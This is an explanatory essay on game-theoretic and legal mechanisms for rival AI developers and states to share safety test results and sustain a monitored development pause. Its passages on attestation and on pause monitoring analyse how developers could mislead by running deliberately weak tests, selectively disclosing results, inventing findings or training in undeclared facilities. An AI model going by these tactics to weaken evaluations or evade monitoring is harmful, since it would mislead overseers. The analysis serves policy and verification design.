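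DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem covers players who also have private information. Any average payoffs the players could reach together can result from an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their information from it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition, where an outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, it shows which equilibria are possible but doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

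In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 offers a share of it, and if country 2 rejects the offer, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a vulnerability in one of two places, which country 1 would attack if it knew which one. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the vulnerability.

Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1 and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2 is strong. An attack on the weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.15.

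| If country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| It discloses nothing, and they fight | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| It lets inspectors in unconditionally | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| It lets them in only on agreed terms | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without disclosure, country 1 offers only 0.2. A strong country 2 rejects this, but country 1 still does better on average than if it offered enough to satisfy a strong opponent. If country 2 let inspectors in unconditionally, it would get a better offer but then lose more to the attack than it would by staying silent, so it stays silent and the two countries fight.

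Conditional disclosure avoids the war. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. These terms also benefit country 1, whose average payoff across strong and weak opponents rises from 0.44 to 0.46.

A developer's weak point could be a training method or a security flaw that appears in the same records as its test results. An earlier version of the work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), shows that the countries would not need conditional disclosure if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. A strong country would then volunteer the proof, so its rival could infer that a country offering none was weak. A developer that could prove a test result without revealing anything else would likewise depend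 less on its rival's promises.

The model assumes that players can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Without that assumption, two developers could satisfy "I reveal mine if you reveal yours" by exchanging lies. The developer in the example, which gains 2 and loses 1.5, would no longer benefit from the exchange once more than a quarter of the rival's results were useless, and sooner if false results led to harmful mistakes.

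### What could play the device's part between companies

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that their devices require more transparency and ability to commit than present-day institutions and AI systems have. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that company bylaws or a government's constitution, as well as software, could serve as a device. But bylaws are a weak substitute, since a company can amend them and outsiders can't see whether its managers follow them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that conditional commitments may be impractical because players have to reveal their strategies or source code to make them.

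The conditional safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI contain part of such a device, but each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met, and neither policy offers to exchange information on fixed terms.

Two rival developers could give their results to an escrow agent, such as a law firm or a government testing institute, which would release both sets or neither. This would prevent one developer from taking the other's results and then refusing to hand over its own. If they had no agent they both trusted, they could exchange results one at a time. With ten results each, whoever went first would risk only a tenth of its information. The developer that received the last result would still have no immediate reason to send its own in return.

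Conditional promises can also become circular, because each side may wait for the other to move. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this for computer programs by using a shared random signal that makes all the programs disclose unconditionally at the same time, with a small probability ε. An opponent can exploit this, but with ε at 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. Companies with an escrow agent can avoid the circular waiting by setting a common deadline.

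Neither a deadline nor an escrow agent ensures that the results are true. An agent with the skill and access could check a result against the developer's logs, but it would then be acting as an evaluator or inspector and would have the same limits.

### Proving that a test ran

A developer may be able to prove a test result without showing anyone its model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes doing this with trusted execution environments, sealed-off parts of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The developer loads its model, and the auditor loads the test questions and the code that runs them. The hardware keeps the data in its memory encrypted while the test runs. It then produces an attestation, a digitally signed statement of what ran and the results, for a public registry.

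The developer does not have to show the auditor its model, nor the auditor show the developer its questions, so the scheme is meant to work even if they distrust each other, as rivals would. Users could also verify that the model they are using passed the audit, so a developer could not test a harmless version and sell another.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a purely mathematical alternative. They let a developer show that a known test gave a stated result on a particular model while keeping the model secret. Readers don't have to trust the maker of the hardware, but producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than running the test. In the two-developer game, each developer gets 2 more per cycle when both report honestly than when both misreport, so neither would use proofs that reduced its payoff by more than that.

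An attestation shows that a stated test ran on a stated model and gave a stated output. This rules out the crudest lie, reporting a false figure. It doesn't show that the elicitation was adequate, that the developer has no stronger model, or that no other test gave a worse result.

Suppose 30 of 100 developers have models above a danger threshold. Ten of them admit it, ten publish false figures, and ten run deliberately weak tests. Readers see 90 reassuring reports, of which 20, or 22%, are misleading. Then suppose every developer has to provide an attestation. If the ten that published false figures become honest, the misleading share falls to 13%. If they switch to weak tests, it stays at 22%, and readers may trust the reports more because each comes with a proof.

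Being able to run extra tests in private can hurt a developer even when one of its tests is fully public. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and reveal only some of the outcomes. If receivers are uncertain enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender could gain by choosing which outcomes to show, the sender does worse than if it could promise to run only one. A developer with an attested result would face the same doubt, since outsiders don't know how many other tests it could run.

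Rivals could reduce this problem by agreeing on the test in advance, or by writing it for each other. Secure hardware would let a developer test a competitor's model without seeing the model or revealing its own methods. But a fixed set of questions is much easier to run this way than a serious attempt at elicitation, in which skilled people try one approach after another for days. A registry of every attested run would also expose a developer that ran the same test several times, though it would miss earlier practice runs on the developer's own machines.

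### The price of a monitored pause

Rivals that have exchanged alarming results may want to pause development, and each needs to know that the other has stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes such a pause between two states, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower secretly advances |
|---|---|---|
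| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader secretly advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan derives these payoffs from values he chose for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

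Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. Monitoring turns up evidence of a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The other country can use a finding only if it comes within the response window, w, the time in months before the secret program wins a decisive position. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−m·w).

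A country that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and they race. The rival prefers restarting to waiting, since waiting would leave it with 0.6, so its threat is credible. Compliance is at least as good as a secret advance if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2·e^(−m·w),

which means that

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires monitoring that produces an average of 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of detection over the window. This low rate is enough because a country that is caught loses much more than it would have gained by escaping notice. If a country tried a secret advance anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

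Monitoring at a rate of m lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, a secret advance would succeed about half the time. The agreement relies on each side calculating that cheating would leave it worse off, so it gives little protection against a government that miscalculates or values victory more than Gan assumes.

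### Why the agreement runs out of time

The response window shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply. Their AI models stay the same, but they keep adding computing power, which in Gan's example doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. A follower that started one at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader, compared with 8.6 months if it started after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years.

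A shorter window requires more monitoring. The burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation once the window falls below 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time reaches that value at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause, and cooperation can no longer be sustained after that.

| Monitoring cost | Time needed to restart | Catch-up time the agreement needs | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
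|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Half | 2 months | 5.45 months | 25.4 |
| Baseline | None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Baseline | 2 months | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Double | None | 13.79 months | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. From then on, the pause is due to end before a secret program could catch up, so the game no longer applies. Cooperation also lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause and this cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%.

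The dates depend on inputs that nobody has measured, and Gan describes them as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. They also depend on the example's assumption that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start still reaches the final stage of development after the leader does, so its breakout would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

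A pause is harder to sustain between closer rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the baseline monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least start. This is discouraging for AI companies, which have taken turns in the lead and may be closer to each other than Gan's two states.

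Danger can reduce the need for monitoring. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that pausing can be in a state's own interest if losing control of the technology would be harmful enough. In some of their cases, both states prefer a joint pause to racing, but each fears that the other will race. In others, the danger is so great that each would pause whatever the other did. In Gan's example, a country that put the risk of catastrophe from a lone breakout at 34% instead of 20% would no longer gain by cheating while its rival paused. But if it expected the rival to race, it would race too.

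Believable test results could therefore make an agreement easier by convincing both sides that the danger is real. But they also give each side a reason to mislead. A country that wanted its rival to stop could exaggerate the danger, and one that planned to break out of the agreement could report results that showed no danger, so that its rival saw no need for strict monitoring.

An agreement needs a credible threat to restart the race, so greater danger does not always help it. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so the follower can cheat without fear of a response. Cooperation can be sustained only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and only until month 10.4.

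### When the accused denies it

Gan assumes in his game that every finding is true and public. He notes that false findings or private monitoring could make agreement harder, and his formulas give a rough idea of how much harder.

Suppose every finding is true, but the accused country denies each one and the other country acts on only some of them. If it acts on half, deterring cheating takes twice as many findings. This has the same effect as doubling the cost of monitoring, so no agreement is possible. At the start of the pause, cooperation is sustainable only if the other country acts on at least 57% of findings. That minimum rises to 80% by month 12 and 97% by month 18.

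False findings reduce the value of the agreement to countries that comply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false finding restarts the race, whether or not anyone has cheated. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.35, the critical window rises to about 7.7 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 16 instead of month 18.9. A country could also invent a finding as an excuse to restart. If its rival kept pausing while it tried to disprove the finding, the accuser would get the breakout payoff of 3.2.

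Disputes are harder to settle when each side has its own evidence, as with private tips between developers. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models firms that share information about computer security, and it also relies on communication between the firms when they have no common public signal. A joint inspectorate that reported to both sides at the same time could supply that signal, provided both sides accepted its judgment.

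The terms of the agreement also affect how easily a country can deny a finding. If the parties promise to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold, the accused can say that its own tests found nothing, which may be technically true if those tests did too little to draw out the model's abilities. If they promise to avoid training runs above a certain size, inspectors can count chips and examine electricity use and training records. The AI Futures Project's pause plan, which motivates Gan's paper, takes the second approach. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited facilities. Limits on computing power depend less on honest test results, but they match the danger less closely, because a small training run can sometimes produce a dangerous model.

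### Inspections that expose secrets

Inspectors who see enough to confirm a pause may also see things that a country or company needs to hide. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020) as arguing that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure a rival of compliance can threaten the inspected country's security. Country 2's weak point is a small example of this conflict.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so he leaves out the security loss from exposure to inspectors. In his example, each country gains 0.64 from the agreement at the start of the pause, after subtracting the resources used for monitoring. Either country would refuse the agreement if its security loss were larger than that. The gain shrinks to 0.30 by month 12 and 0.04 by month 18, so even a small security loss would end the agreement early.

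Technology could let each side verify a claim without seeing the evidence behind it. Secure hardware, for example, could confirm that a model scored below an agreed level and release only that answer. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a more ambitious arrangement for AI systems that negotiate with each other, in which copies of the systems would inspect each other's full code inside a secure box and send out only the resulting decisions. If a copy tried to pass on something that another side had refused to disclose, the box would delete everything inside it. They suggest that secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result while keeping each party's inputs secret, might help build such a system.

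This reply works best when the secret and the evidence are separate. But a test score can itself be the secret, and even reporting only whether it is above or below a threshold may lead a rival to speed up, as in the race models.

Secure hardware also cannot reveal a computer that nobody has declared. A country could run every agreed test in one data center and train a stronger model in another. To rule that out, inspectors would have to search for hidden facilities, which brings back the intrusion that Coe and Vaynman describe. A government may distrust hardware made in a rival's territory, or fear that the rival knows of a flaw in it. These methods could make agreements possible between parties that mainly fear losing trade secrets, but would help less when governments fear hidden sites.

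### What competition law allows

Companies face a legal limit as well, because an agreement among competitors to hold back can look like a cartel. Section 1 of the US Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. Courts judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

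A joint pause is one of the hard cases. Developers would tell each other when a model failed a safety test, and all would stop until they had dealt with the risk. Felstead thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, which the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. Exchanging test results alone carries less legal risk, especially if developers leave out prices and release plans.

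The suspicion is reasonable because developers would enforce honesty with the same methods that Green and Porter's cartel uses to enforce its agreement. If companies can see each other's unreleased models and punish anyone who moves too fast, they could also use that power to delay better products and keep prices high. Customers would find it hard to tell whether companies had paused for safety or for profit.

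Uncertainty about the law can prevent even agreements that courts would uphold. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI covered only public models. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines for collaboration between competitors.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already helps with joint research by requiring courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying projects. It can also limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. Suppose an exchange of results is worth 2 to a developer, and there is a 5% chance that a court will find it caused harm of 20. The developer would refuse under triple damages, where the expected loss is 3, but go ahead under single damages, where it is 1. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, however,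 so it would not protect a joint pause.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with time limits. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. That law might already cover some test results on hacking, though he considers this uncertain. Without new legislation, developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance.

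A company that acts alone faces less legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Felstead makes this point about OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. A promise only to stop competing might count as a unilateral decision, but assistance presumably needs the other side's consent. By the same reasoning, a conditional policy such as Anthropic's, which commits only Anthropic, is probably legally safer than a joint pause, but it is a weaker commitment because rivals have promised nothing in return.
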